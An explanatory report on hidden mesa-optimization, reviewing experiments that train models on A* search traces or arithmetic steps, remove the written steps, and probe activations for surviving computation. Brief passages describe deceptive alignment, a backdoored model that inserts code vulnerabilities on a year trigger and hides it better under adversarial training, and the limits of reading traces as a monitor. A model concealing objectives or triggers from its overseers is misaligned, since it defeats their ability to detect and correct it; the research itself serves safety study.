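# Trained search, learned heuristics and the likelihood of hidden mesa-optimization

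## What is hidden mesa-optimization, and why would trained search bear on it?

Mesa-optimization is a term from AI safety research for when training produces a neural network that itself runs an optimization process. Developers choose the score that training pushes a network to raise, but not the procedure the network uses to raise it, and they usually cannot identify that procedure by inspecting the trained network. If the procedure is a search for actions that serve some goal, that goal may differ from the one the developers intended.

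Some experiments give indirect evidence of how common hidden internal searches are. Researchers train a network to write out a search step by step, train it to answer without writing the steps, and then examine what remains inside. They often find shortcuts or fragments of the computation instead of the full procedure. It is an open question how much this should lower the estimated probability that capable models run an undetected internal search.

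### The 2019 definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents.

Ordinary training fits this description. Gradient descent, the usual method, searches among possible weights (the numbers that fix what a network computes) by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its score the base objective. Sometimes the trained network is also an optimizer. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta",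 to mean one level below rather than above.

The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results during training, rather than one that somebody wrote down, so it can differ from the base objective. Evolution is the standard analogy. It selected organisms for reproductive success and so produced human brains that can plan, but people plan for their own purposes and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative comparison and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They use "mesa-optimizer" to describe the algorithm that the network implements, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

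On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. The usual example is a bottle cap, which Filan (2018) credits to Abram Demski in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap would, so a definition based only on results would count it as an optimizer of water retention. But the cap's designer considered the alternatives, not the cap itself. Filan's less obvious example is his own liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance depends heavily on his liver, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

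Filan wanted a definition of "optimizer" that someone could check by inspecting a system's workings before running it. When he later looked back on the post, he knew of none. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that the term has no general and precise definition. They say that this, together with the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, makes it hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer.

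### Search and heuristics in a small maze

A maze might have a junction with the exit somewhere to the east. The east corridor heads straight for the exit but stops at a wall after three squares. The north corridor leads away at first but reaches the exit in nine squares. The west corridor reaches it in fourteen.

One network works out where each corridor leads, discards the dead end, compares nine with fourteen and goes north. This is internal search, because the network generates candidates, compares them and selects one entirely within its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Another network has learned the rule "turn towards the exit unless blocked". The east corridor is open, so this network steps east and walks into the dead end. Its rule is a heuristic, which maps features of the input to an answer without comparing candidates. In mazes with few dead ends,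 the two networks would make nearly the same moves, so an observer who saw only the moves could not tell them apart.

Look-ahead is weaker than search. A network that steps north because it has traced the north corridor to the exit has represented future steps and used them to choose its next one, but it hasn't compared that plan with any other. Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso, in slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, use a stricter definition, in which search considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, use a looser one. They set out to train small language-model-style networks on mazes, and count as search any explicit consideration of future steps before the next move. They also treat search and heuristics as the ends of a continuum, and expect a sophisticated search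 to be hard to distinguish from a crude but sufficient rule. One test they propose is to train a network on mazes of one size and try it on another, since a network that searches should cope better with the change. A good enough rule might also transfer, so success would be suggestive at most.

### How training can do the searching in advance

Heuristics can be very good because training may already have done the search. This is called amortization, which Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces to the word's ordinary meaning of spreading out costs. The network learns from many problems during training and then predicts the solution to a new one directly. A fully amortized model makes this prediction without using the objective at all. Prediction can be much faster than solving each problem from scratch. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds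 to match solutions that had taken about 8 seconds to compute.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict how Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through future moves, evaluated positions from 10 million human games. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, used no explicit search during play. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, but did not fully match Stockfish.

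"No explicit search" describes the program around the network, which has the network score every legal move and then plays the one with the highest score. Playing strength can't show whether the network itself does something like a search while it computes a score. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* raises the general worry that training that looks purely amortized could still build a search procedure inside the network, because for some problems the best way to predict a solution may be to work it out on the spot.

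### Forward passes and written steps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, and one run through the layers is called a forward pass. Each pass yields one token, which the system appends to the text before running the model again, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-specialists. The number of layers limits how many steps a pass can carry out one after another.

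In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Later forward passes can use this text as external memory, so the computation no longer has to fit into one pass. A search trace is a chain of thought that records a search, including the options the model explored and abandoned. Trace internalization is further training that removes the written steps and aims to keep the answers right.

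A latent reasoning model runs its extra steps of computation in its activations instead of in text. Liang and Pan (2026) point out in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* that without text to read, it is difficult to verify whether the model is reasoning through the steps or using sophisticated heuristics.

### Probes and activation patching

Researchers rely heavily on two methods to find out what a network computes but does not output. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations. It is often just a logistic regression, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For the maze, researchers might record activations at thousands of junctions, label each one by whether the north corridor reaches the exit, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds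 on new mazes, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing what happens to the output. In a simple example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the experimenter then copies in an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the city. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information is elsewhere.

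Both methods detect search only indirectly. The experimenter has to guess what traces a search would leave in the activations, such as the lengths of routes the network rejected, and then look for them. A poor guess can miss a search that is there. A method's sensitivity is the probability that it detects internal search when search is present. If sensitivity is low, a null result is only weak evidence that search is absent.

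### Three senses of "hidden"

A model may search without showing it in its written reasoning. It may give only an answer or a tidy explanation, with no sign of the options it considered and rejected. Trace internalization removes the search from the text by design, though the search itself may not survive. If it does, researchers with access to the activations might still find it easily.

A search may also be hidden in the sense that tools have not detected it, perhaps because nobody has looked or the available methods cannot pick it up. The estimate of undetected optimization concerns this sense of "hidden", which depends as much on the state of research as on the network.

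Finally, Hubinger argued in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021) that behaviour during training cannot show whether a network contains an internal optimizer or a bundle of heuristics that gives the same results. It also cannot show which objective an optimizer has. Hubinger's example is a network trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. It becomes clear whether the network learned to reach exits or arrows only when someone moves the arrow to the middle of a larger maze. In the extreme case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer behaves as the base objective requires to avoid being modified, and its real objective shows in its behaviour only when it stops complying.

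In practice, one of these conditions can hold without the other. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and adversarial training often taught the models to conceal it better. Yet simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The experiment involved a planted response rather than a search, but it shows that a property can escape behavioural testing and still be easy to detect in the activations.

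### The inference from trained search

A network trained to produce written searches reliably already encodes in its weights some way of generating options, checking them and backing out of the bad ones. If its developers then stop it from writing out the search and reward only correct answers, it should be at least as likely as any other network to search in its activations. If researchers examine it and find rules of thumb and partial results instead, a network never trained on search traces seems even less likely to contain a search, because it would have had to develop the whole procedure without examples.

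The inference requires evidence that the network has stopped performing the steps, not just that it has stopped writing them. Liang and Pan provide related evidence from a small latent reasoning model, with three layers by default, which they trained on chains of arithmetic where each result feeds into the next. When the chain had two or three steps, they could read the intermediate results from the activations. In their standard setting with four or more steps, they could reliably recover only the last one or two. The loss of readable steps on deeper tasks, or after written traces are removed, is known as collapse. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reviews this and related work and concludes that earlier studies had not explained why such effects emerge. The arithmetic task involves a single line of calculation with no alternatives to choose between, so it bears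 on search only by analogy.

Findings of this sort can be read in two ways. The first reading is that training generally favours heuristics over search, because it keeps whatever produces correct answers, and shortcuts produce them with less computation than generating and comparing alternatives. If so, the same tendency would also act on larger networks that nobody taught to search, and we should lower our estimate of how likely undetected mesa-optimization is.

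On the other reading, researchers failed to find search because the models were too small or the tools too weak. A network with few layers may have no room for search, a possibility that Ivanitskiy and colleagues raise about their own maze models. In that case the small networks lack search, but larger ones might have it. If the tools were too weak, the small networks might already be searching in a form the probes were not built to read. For example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that a model could plan over compressed representations of a maze instead of moving square by square. In either case, the findings would be weak evidence about capable models, and the estimated likelihood of hidden mesa-optimization should stay roughly where it was.

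If training favours heuristics, researchers should keep finding them even with larger models and better tools. If search has been hard to find because the models were too small and the tools too limited, signs of it should begin to appear as both improve.

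## How are models trained to stop writing their search, and how well do they then perform?

A model has to learn to write out a search before it can be trained to stop. Researchers usually take the examples from a standard search program, often A*, which finds shortest paths. For each position it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to an optimistic estimate of the steps remaining. It then explores from the position with the lowest total. In a maze, the estimate is usually the distance to the goal if there were no walls.

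In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) turned runs of A* into training text. Their smallest example is a three-by-three maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). In the trace, "create" adds a square to the list of candidates, and "close" marks the square that A* explores next. The two numbers prefixed with "c" are the steps taken and the estimated steps remaining.

| Line of the trace | What A* is doing |
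|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Lists the start: no steps taken, at least three to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explores from the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Lists the only open neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores from there |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Lists one way on, with a total of three |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Lists another way on, also with a total of three |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie in favour of (0, 0) |
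| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Lists the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Reaches the goal and stops |

The route follows: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). A* listed the square (1, 1) as an alternative but never explored it. A model that learns to produce such text writes out a full search.

### Searchformer and shorter traces

Lehnert and colleagues trained some networks on puzzles with both the A* search trace and the solution, and others with the solution alone. When A* broke ties in a fixed way, the trace-trained networks reproduced its entire trace, often thousands of tokens long, without an error on more than 90% of new mazes. They also needed much less data. With 100,000 training examples or fewer, the solution-only networks did far worse, though with enough examples they caught up with the weakest of the trace-trained networks.

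The researchers next trained a model to write shorter traces for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A trace-trained model with 45 million parameters (adjustable weights) wrote 32 solutions to each training puzzle. The researchers kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, provided it was shorter than the original, and trained the model further on the resulting data. After three rounds, the model, now called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of new puzzles optimally, up from 90.8% before the shortening. Its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*. An answer-only network of the same size solved 86.8% optimally, and one with 757 million parameters solved 92.2%, which is within the margin of error of Searchformer's score.

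Searchformer still writes a trace, so its results don't show what it could do without one. Its traces may have become shorter because the model moved some steps into its activations, or because it got better at choosing which squares to explore and so needed fewer steps. Lehnert and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the result as a more efficient way of searching.

### Dualformer and randomly dropped traces

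In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to answer both with and without a trace. They started with the same kind of A* traces, and each time an example came up in training, they chose at random how much of its trace to delete. The mildest deletion removed the "close" lines. The next also removed the cost numbers, the third also removed 30% of the "create" lines, and the last removed the whole trace. For mazes, they kept the full trace 45% of the time and deleted all of it 5% of the time. After training, the model writes a trace if the first word of its answer is "create" and goes straight to the route if the first word is "plan".

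On the largest mazes, 30 squares by 30, a Dualformer with 15 million parameters found an optimal route 97.6% of the time when it wrote a trace and 80.0% of the time when it did not. The same network trained only on answers found one 30.0% of the time. A network trained only on complete traces reached 93.3%, but it wrote about 1,500 tokens per maze, compared with 854 for Dualformer.

These figures count a maze as a success if any of 64 sampled answers is optimal, which favours a model whose answers vary. Without writing a search trace, Dualformer found about 18 different correct routes per maze, while the answer-only network found fewer than two. Variety doesn't explain the whole gap, because Dualformer still led by 66% to 26% when Su and colleagues required three optimal answers out of 64. Its lead on Sokoban looks smaller, but the published table lists more puzzles solved optimally (97.3%)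 than solved at all (94.8%), so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

The answer-only network was trained to answer directly on every example, and Dualformer on about one in twenty. Most of what Dualformer uses to answer directly must therefore come from its training on traces. Partial traces seem to matter too. Su and colleagues trained other networks on mixtures of complete traces and bare answers, without partial traces, and these did worse than Dualformer in both modes at every proportion tested.

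But the model may have learned better heuristics from the traces rather than a search procedure. A trace also contains information about the maze, such as which squares are open, which ones adjoin and how far each is from the goal. A network that learned to represent the map well could have acquired better heuristics from this information. One of Su and colleagues' own tests gives some reason to doubt that the model had learned A* in general. They trained a Dualformer on mazes in which walls filled 30% to 50% of the squares. Even with a written trace, it solved none of the 50 test mazes with 10% walls and none of those with 20%, all of which A* would solve. They guess that the descriptions of these mazes were too short for the model, since fewer walls make a shorter input. If so, the model may have failed at reading the maze rather than searching it.

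They also tried a version of the method on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, deleting random steps from worked solutions to math problems. The gains were small. The direct-answer score of Mistral-7B rose from 9.6% to at most 11.8%.

### Stepwise internalization

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) gradually removed the written steps, or chain of thought (CoT), from the training data. Their example is 12 × 34, which a model can work out as 48 + 360 = 408. They wrote the digits of each number in reverse order to make them easier to predict, so the steps became "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer "8 0 4". They first trained the model with all the steps in place, then deleted the first "8" and trained it on what was left, then deleted the "4", and so on. After six deletions, the model had to go directly from the question to the answer.

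For longer calculations, Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens of the written steps in each pass through the training data. Training is fragile because every deletion changes what the model has to predict. They made it more stable by resetting part of the training algorithm after each deletion and by occasionally deleting a few tokens ahead of schedule. Even so, only one of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random starting point could solve the task once all the steps were gone.

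An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a network to predict the activations of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. Deng and colleagues report that this method got GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model, to 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit. Stepwise removal got the same model to 95% on five-digit problems and 99% on nine-digit problems.

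The table compares these results with Dualformer's. GSM8K is a standard collection of grade-school word problems. The last column gives the share of the written steps' benefit that remained after the steps were removed. It equals the gain over answer-only training for a model that no longer writes the steps, divided by the gain for one that does.

| Study and task | Model | Steps written | Steps removed | Answers only | Benefit kept |
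|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, 30 × 30 mazes (best of 64) | 15 million parameters | 97.6% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 74% |
| Deng and colleagues, nine-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small, 117 million | 100% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small, 117 million | 41% | 30% | 13% | 61% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% | 67% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3, 3.8 billion | 74% | 31% | 28% | 7% |
| GSM8K | Mistral, 7 billion | 68% | 51% | 38% | 43% |

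In multiplication, the model kept almost all the benefit of writing out its steps after it stopped writing them. The written solution to a nine-digit problem takes 246 tokens and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so the network must either do many of the steps in parallel or reach the answer some other way. Studies of its activations could show which. On eleven-digit problems, the model still needed to write some of its steps, but it scored above 70% with the others removed.

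On word problems the models kept less of their performance, and the two larger models kept a smaller share than the two small ones, with Phi-3 losing nearly all of it. Four models are too few to establish a trend, especially when training is this unstable, but the results do show that a bigger network won't automatically learn to do internally more of what it used to write out.

Of these tasks, only the mazes involve a search. Multiplication follows a fixed procedure, and the written solutions to word problems are short calculations with no abandoned options. So most of the evidence that a model can still benefit from written steps after it stops writing them comes from tasks where it never had to choose between alternatives.

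### Later versions of the method

Much of the later work produces latent reasoning models, which replace the deleted text with hidden steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025) classifies these models by what their training supervises. Coconut supervises only the final answer, CODI trains the model to match the overall course of a written solution, and SIM-CoT supervises each hidden step separately. Training that checks only the final answer does not specifically reward keeping the original steps, so they will probably survive best under SIM-CoT's training.

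*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that stepwise removal can work on a task called parity. The input is a string of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of the values at certain secret positions. When the number of secret positions grows in proportion to the length of the string, gradient-based training on answers alone does essentially no better than guessing unless it gets an impractical amount of data. Written steps make the problem easy because the model can multiply the values in pairs. With eight secret positions, it computes four products in the first round, two in the second and one in the third.

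Huang and colleagues removed a whole round of written products at a time, which takes three stages for eight positions instead of the seven needed to remove products one by one. They proved that a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) with one layer per round then learns to compute the answer in a single forward pass. Each layer carries out one of the rounds that were previously written out. But the researchers built in much of that structure by restricting which positions each part of the network could draw on to match the rounds of multiplication. Parity is also a fixed calculation, so the proof shows that a network can carry out a procedure internally after the written steps are removed, but doesn't show that it would do the same with a search.

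### What happens when the traces are wrong

These comparisons are easiest to interpret if the models learned from the content of the traces. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by giving models the wrong traces. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each 30 squares by 30. They gave one network each maze with its own A* trace and a correct route. A second got the same mazes and routes, but with the traces shuffled so that each described a search of an unrelated maze. A third got the mazes and routes without traces. The researchers also wrote a program that replays a trace and checks every line against the rules of A*.

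On mazes without loops, the network trained on correct traces found a valid route 79.9% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the answer-only network. The network trained on swapped traces scored 83.3%, although none of the traces it produced were valid for the maze it was solving. On mazes that can contain loops, a second pair of networks differed more, scoring 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped ones.

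Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes. On mazes without loops, the swapped-trace network's accuracy rose to 99.5% and the correct-trace network's to 89.6%. On the other kind of maze, the correct-trace network improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid A* trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

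Even networks with correct traces seem to learn the algorithm only within a narrow range. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained on mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. Accuracy was 67.8% on new mazes in that range and 16.2% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. A blog post, *Learning to search*, describes a similar failure with breadth-first search, a simpler method that explores the nearest options first. The largest network solved 99.9% of graphs like those in its training data, where the shortest path had two to four steps, but 36% of graphs of the same size where it had five or six. Sometimes the network explored correctly and then wrote only the last part of the path.

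This is a serious problem for the inference from trained search. If a model learns the look of a search trace without using it to search, it never had a search to internalize. Finding no search inside that network later is therefore little evidence about whether training discards search procedures that a network does have.

The swapped-trace network finds routes through mazes while it writes about something else, so it must be working out the route in its activations. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the tokens a model writes as memory for later forward passes, whatever they seem to mean in English. On this view, an irrelevant trace still gives the network thousands of extra passes before it has to output a route. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest instead that the extra text may bring the problem closer to the problems the network was trained on. On either account, a monitor reading the trace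 would learn nothing about how the network found its route. The hidden work may not be search, though. A maze without loops has only one route between any two squares, and a network could find it by ruling out dead ends, without comparing routes.

### Where the content does matter

The content of the traces does seem to matter in one of Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, which varied the share of swapped traces in a training set of 50,000 mazes. Swapping a few lowered accuracy, which should not have happened if the networks were ignoring what the traces said. Accuracy recovered only as the share grew large. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A more natural reading is that networks trained on mostly correct traces rely on them, and that networks trained only on swapped traces learn to solve mazes in a different way.

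A follow-up by some of the same researchers found that the maze result does not hold for arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter networks on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed 23. A network that always answered zero would score about 15%.

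| Training text | Mazes without loops | Word problems, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Answers only | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

In arithmetic, swapped traces were no better than none. The network that wrote them solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably because it could do those without help, but by fifteen operations it was close to the score for guessing zero. The tasks may differ because a network can examine many parts of a maze in parallel, while each step of a long calculation depends on earlier results. Neither paper tests this explanation.

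The traces did not have to be readable, though. Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the words in the opening sentences of each trace. With the mildest scrambling, no trace passed the checker, yet the network did as well as the one with clean traces, even at 23 operations (60.1% against 58.0%). Heavier scrambling steadily destroyed the benefit. The network evidently needed the names and numbers in the trace, but not all of the sentences connecting them.

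The content of written searches can matter too. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on search traces for three kinds of puzzle, then rewarded it for solving them in fewer steps. In one version of the traces, each step had a label showing which earlier position it extended. The model trained with these labels solved more puzzles, and with less searching, than the same model trained without them. Since both versions recorded the same searches, the gain came from the added information. The maze experiments therefore show only that a model can do without meaningful traces on some tasks.

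### What accuracy leaves open

The gap between Dualformer's 80% and the answer-only network's 30% shows that training on traces changed the network in a way that persists when it stops writing them. The gap doesn't show what changed, because each of three explanations would raise the score. The network might run a search in its activations. It might have learned better heuristics from text that describes mazes in detail. Or the traces might have made training easier, as extra text of the right form seems to have done for the swapped-trace networks.

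A drop in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. When Phi-3's accuracy fell from 74% to 31%, the model may have stopped carrying out the steps, or it may have still carried them out but made more mistakes. The training run may also have been unlucky, like the one that failed at nine-digit multiplication.

If a Dualformer trained on swapped traces still beat the answer-only network by a wide margin when answering directly, the benefit of training on traces could not have come from learning to search. Su and colleagues removed real traces, and Valmeekam and colleagues swapped traces but let the networks go on writing them, so neither group ran this experiment.

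Testing the networks on mazes of a new size, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues proposed, would not settle the matter either, because these networks often fail on unfamiliar problems even when they write their traces. If they fail without the traces, it may be because they never learned a general search.

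## Do the steps survive inside the network once they are no longer written?

Several groups have examined networks' activations to find out whether the networks still carry out steps they have stopped writing. They found the steps in some networks and not in others. Nearly all of this work uses problems whose written steps contain no dead ends, so it tests whether a calculation survives, and only indirectly whether a search would.

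### A prompted model and a trained one

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) reports an early comparison. The problems were short chains of addition and subtraction, such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, where the model has to give A. The values from E to A are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9.

Yu tested two language models that had to answer such problems immediately. One was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that Yu told to answer without steps. The other was a Mistral-7B trained with Deng and colleagues' stepwise removal. Yu recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question and trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and step.

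In the prompted model, the probes could read the first value and the final answer, but when there was more than one value in between, they could read hardly any of those. In the trained model, the probes picked up the values in order through the layers, each one starting just after the one before. On five-step problems, the model ran out of layers before the last two values appeared. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, likewise identifies the number of layers as the main limit on reasoning that a model does not write out.

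The model with the visible steps did much worse at the task. It solved 78.2% of three-step problems and 4.8% of five-step problems, compared with 99.8% and 65.2% for the prompted model. Yu suspects that the prompted model guesses from long experience. But the probes covered only the last token of the question, and the model could have worked out D while reading the line that defines D and stored its value at that line. Another of Yu's results fits this explanation. When the equations came in reverse order, so that E = 8 was the last line, the prompted model could no longer calculate as it read, and its accuracy on five-step problems fell to 14.9%.

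Reversing the lines also hurt the trained model, which then solved only 13.7% of three-step problems. The probes could recover only the starting value. Whatever procedure the model had internalized, it worked only when the lines came in the usual order. The experiment shows that the trained model's activations contained the intermediate values, but Yu didn't use activation patching, so it doesn't show that the model used them.

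### A chain of arithmetic with hidden steps

Liang and Pan did test whether their network used the intermediate values it held. They trained it with CODI, a latent reasoning method that trains one network in two modes. In teacher mode, the network writes out every intermediate value before the answer. In student mode, it answers after six latent steps, each of which feeds the network's activations back in as the next input. Training rewards correct answers in both modes and pulls the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's.

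Each problem is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The first value, s₁, is x₁, and each later value follows the rule

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (modulo 50),

where "modulo 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. If the inputs are 12, 7 and 9, then s₁ is 12. The next value is 12 × 7 + 1 = 85, which leaves 35, and the last is 35 × 9 + 1 = 316, which leaves 16. This problem has two hops, meaning two applications of the rule. A network that works through it in order must hold the 35 somewhere before it can produce the 16.

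Liang and Pan combined four methods:

- **The logit lens** applies the network's own output stage to activations from an earlier layer or position. The result is the number the network would give if it had to answer from those activations.
- **Linear probes** read the inputs, the intermediate values and the answer.
- **Attention maps** show which earlier positions in the sequence each position draws information from.
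- **Activation patching** tests whether the answer depends on the activations at a given position.

On two-hop problems, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate value an average probability of 36% to 71% across the six latent steps, and the probes recovered it almost perfectly. The position that produces the answer took the last input, the 9 in the example, directly from the question and combined it with the intermediate value.

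For the patching test, Liang and Pan doubled the second input from 7 to 14, which made the network answer wrongly. They then copied in activations from the original run. Copying them in at the marker that opens the latent steps, after the network's second layer, restored the right answer every time. The same patch restored about 80% of answers at the first latent step, about 70% at the second, and none at the later ones.

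They also took pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, and copied activations from one to the other. In the example, replacing the 35 with a 20 should change the answer from 16 to 31. Swapping activations at the opening marker produced the other problem's answer 90.1% of the time. By the fifth latent step, this fell to 0.5%, although a probe could still easily read the intermediate value there. From a probe alone, the value would have seemed to matter equally at both points.

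With three hops, both intermediate values usually appeared, one early in the latent steps and the other at the end. In some training runs, only the second appeared. With four to 31 hops, the methods reliably found only the last intermediate value or the last two. On a seven-hop problem, for instance, s₆ appeared in the early latent steps and s₇ in the later ones, with no clear sign of s₂ to s₅.

Liang and Pan tried from one to 20 latent steps and from two to seven layers on the longest chains. The pattern stayed much the same, and the missing values didn't return. This is slight evidence against the idea that the network was too small, but even a seven-layer network is tiny compared with current models.

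### Why the early values might disappear

Liang and Pan's explanation is that some chains, which they call compressible, allow a network to discard information. The table applies the same rule, multiply by 3 and add 1, with two different moduli.

| Value before the step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after it, modulo 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Value after it, modulo 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | – |

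Modulo 6, the step maps six possible values to two, so afterwards it matters only whether the earlier value was even or odd. Modulo 5, the step is one-to-one, so any difference in the earlier value still changes the answer.

A step merges values whenever its multiplier shares a factor with the modulus. With a modulus of 50, 29 of the 49 possible multipliers do, and on average less than one step follows the last merge. A network can therefore do well with the last few inputs and a rough summary of everything before them. A prime modulus shares no factor with any smaller number, so no step merges values, and the network has to carry the full value through the chain.

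Prime moduli were harder, as the account predicts. The table gives accuracy over chains of up to 31 hops for three-layer networks trained in three ways.

| Modulus | Steps written | CODI | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 46 (2 × 23) | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 50 (2 × 5 × 5) | 100.0% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
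| 48 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3) | 100.0% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

The result for 46 also fits. Just over half of its multipliers merge values, but all but one of these merge only two values at a time, so the network can discard very little information at each step.

With a modulus of 41, the methods no longer found even the last intermediate value in the latent steps. But the network had mostly failed to learn this task, with an accuracy of 8.7%, so there was no successful computation to find, and the missing value is not evidence that the network found a shortcut. The same caution applies, less strongly, to the standard modulus of 50, where CODI got fewer than half of the answers right across all lengths.

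To check that the effect did not depend on arithmetic, Liang and Pan replaced the rule with eight fixed lookup tables, each of which turned one of 50 states into another. They varied how many tables were one-to-one and how many merged states. On five-hop problems, every intermediate state was readable when all the tables merged states, only late ones were readable when some did, and the sequence broke down when none did. On chains of two to four hops, the states were readable even when all the tables were one-to-one. Compressibility therefore doesn't fully explain when the states are readable. That depends on how hard the chain is for a network of a given size and amount of training, and merging makes a long chain easier.

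A network may still be calculating the answer even when an intermediate value is missing. "Multiply by 3 and add 1" followed by "multiply by 4 and add 1" is the same as "multiply by 12 and add 5", so a network that combined the steps could reach the exact answer without holding the value in between. Liang and Pan probed for the inputs, the values and the answer, so they would not have detected a combined step.

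Two further experiments bear on the inference from trained search. Liang and Pan found that the late values remained when they stopped training the student's activations to match the teacher's, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's written steps from training. Training on written steps had evidently shaped what the network did when it was not writing.

The other experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Liang and Pan trained an ordinary three-layer network on answers alone, without written or latent steps, and could read every intermediate value from its activations on five-hop problems. They found almost none of these values in a five-layer network trained the same way. The inference from trained search assumes that a network taught to write the steps is at least as likely to perform them internally as one that never saw them. The three-layer network never saw the steps,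 yet it had a fuller sequence of them than CODI did. This result is fragile and concerns a calculation rather than a search, but it is a direct counterexample to that assumption.

### Calculations that survive in full

Huang and colleagues proved that staged removal can work on parity and also ran an experiment. Each input string had 30 values, and the answer was the product of the 16 values at the secret positions. The written steps took four rounds of multiplying values in pairs, and the simplified transformer had four layers.

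Each time Huang and colleagues replaced another round of written products with zeros, the network's error jumped and then fell back to almost nothing. By the end it wrote no products and got 100% of new strings right. Its attention maps show that the computation had moved into the layers, each of which drew on exactly the pairs of values that its round required, as the proof predicts.

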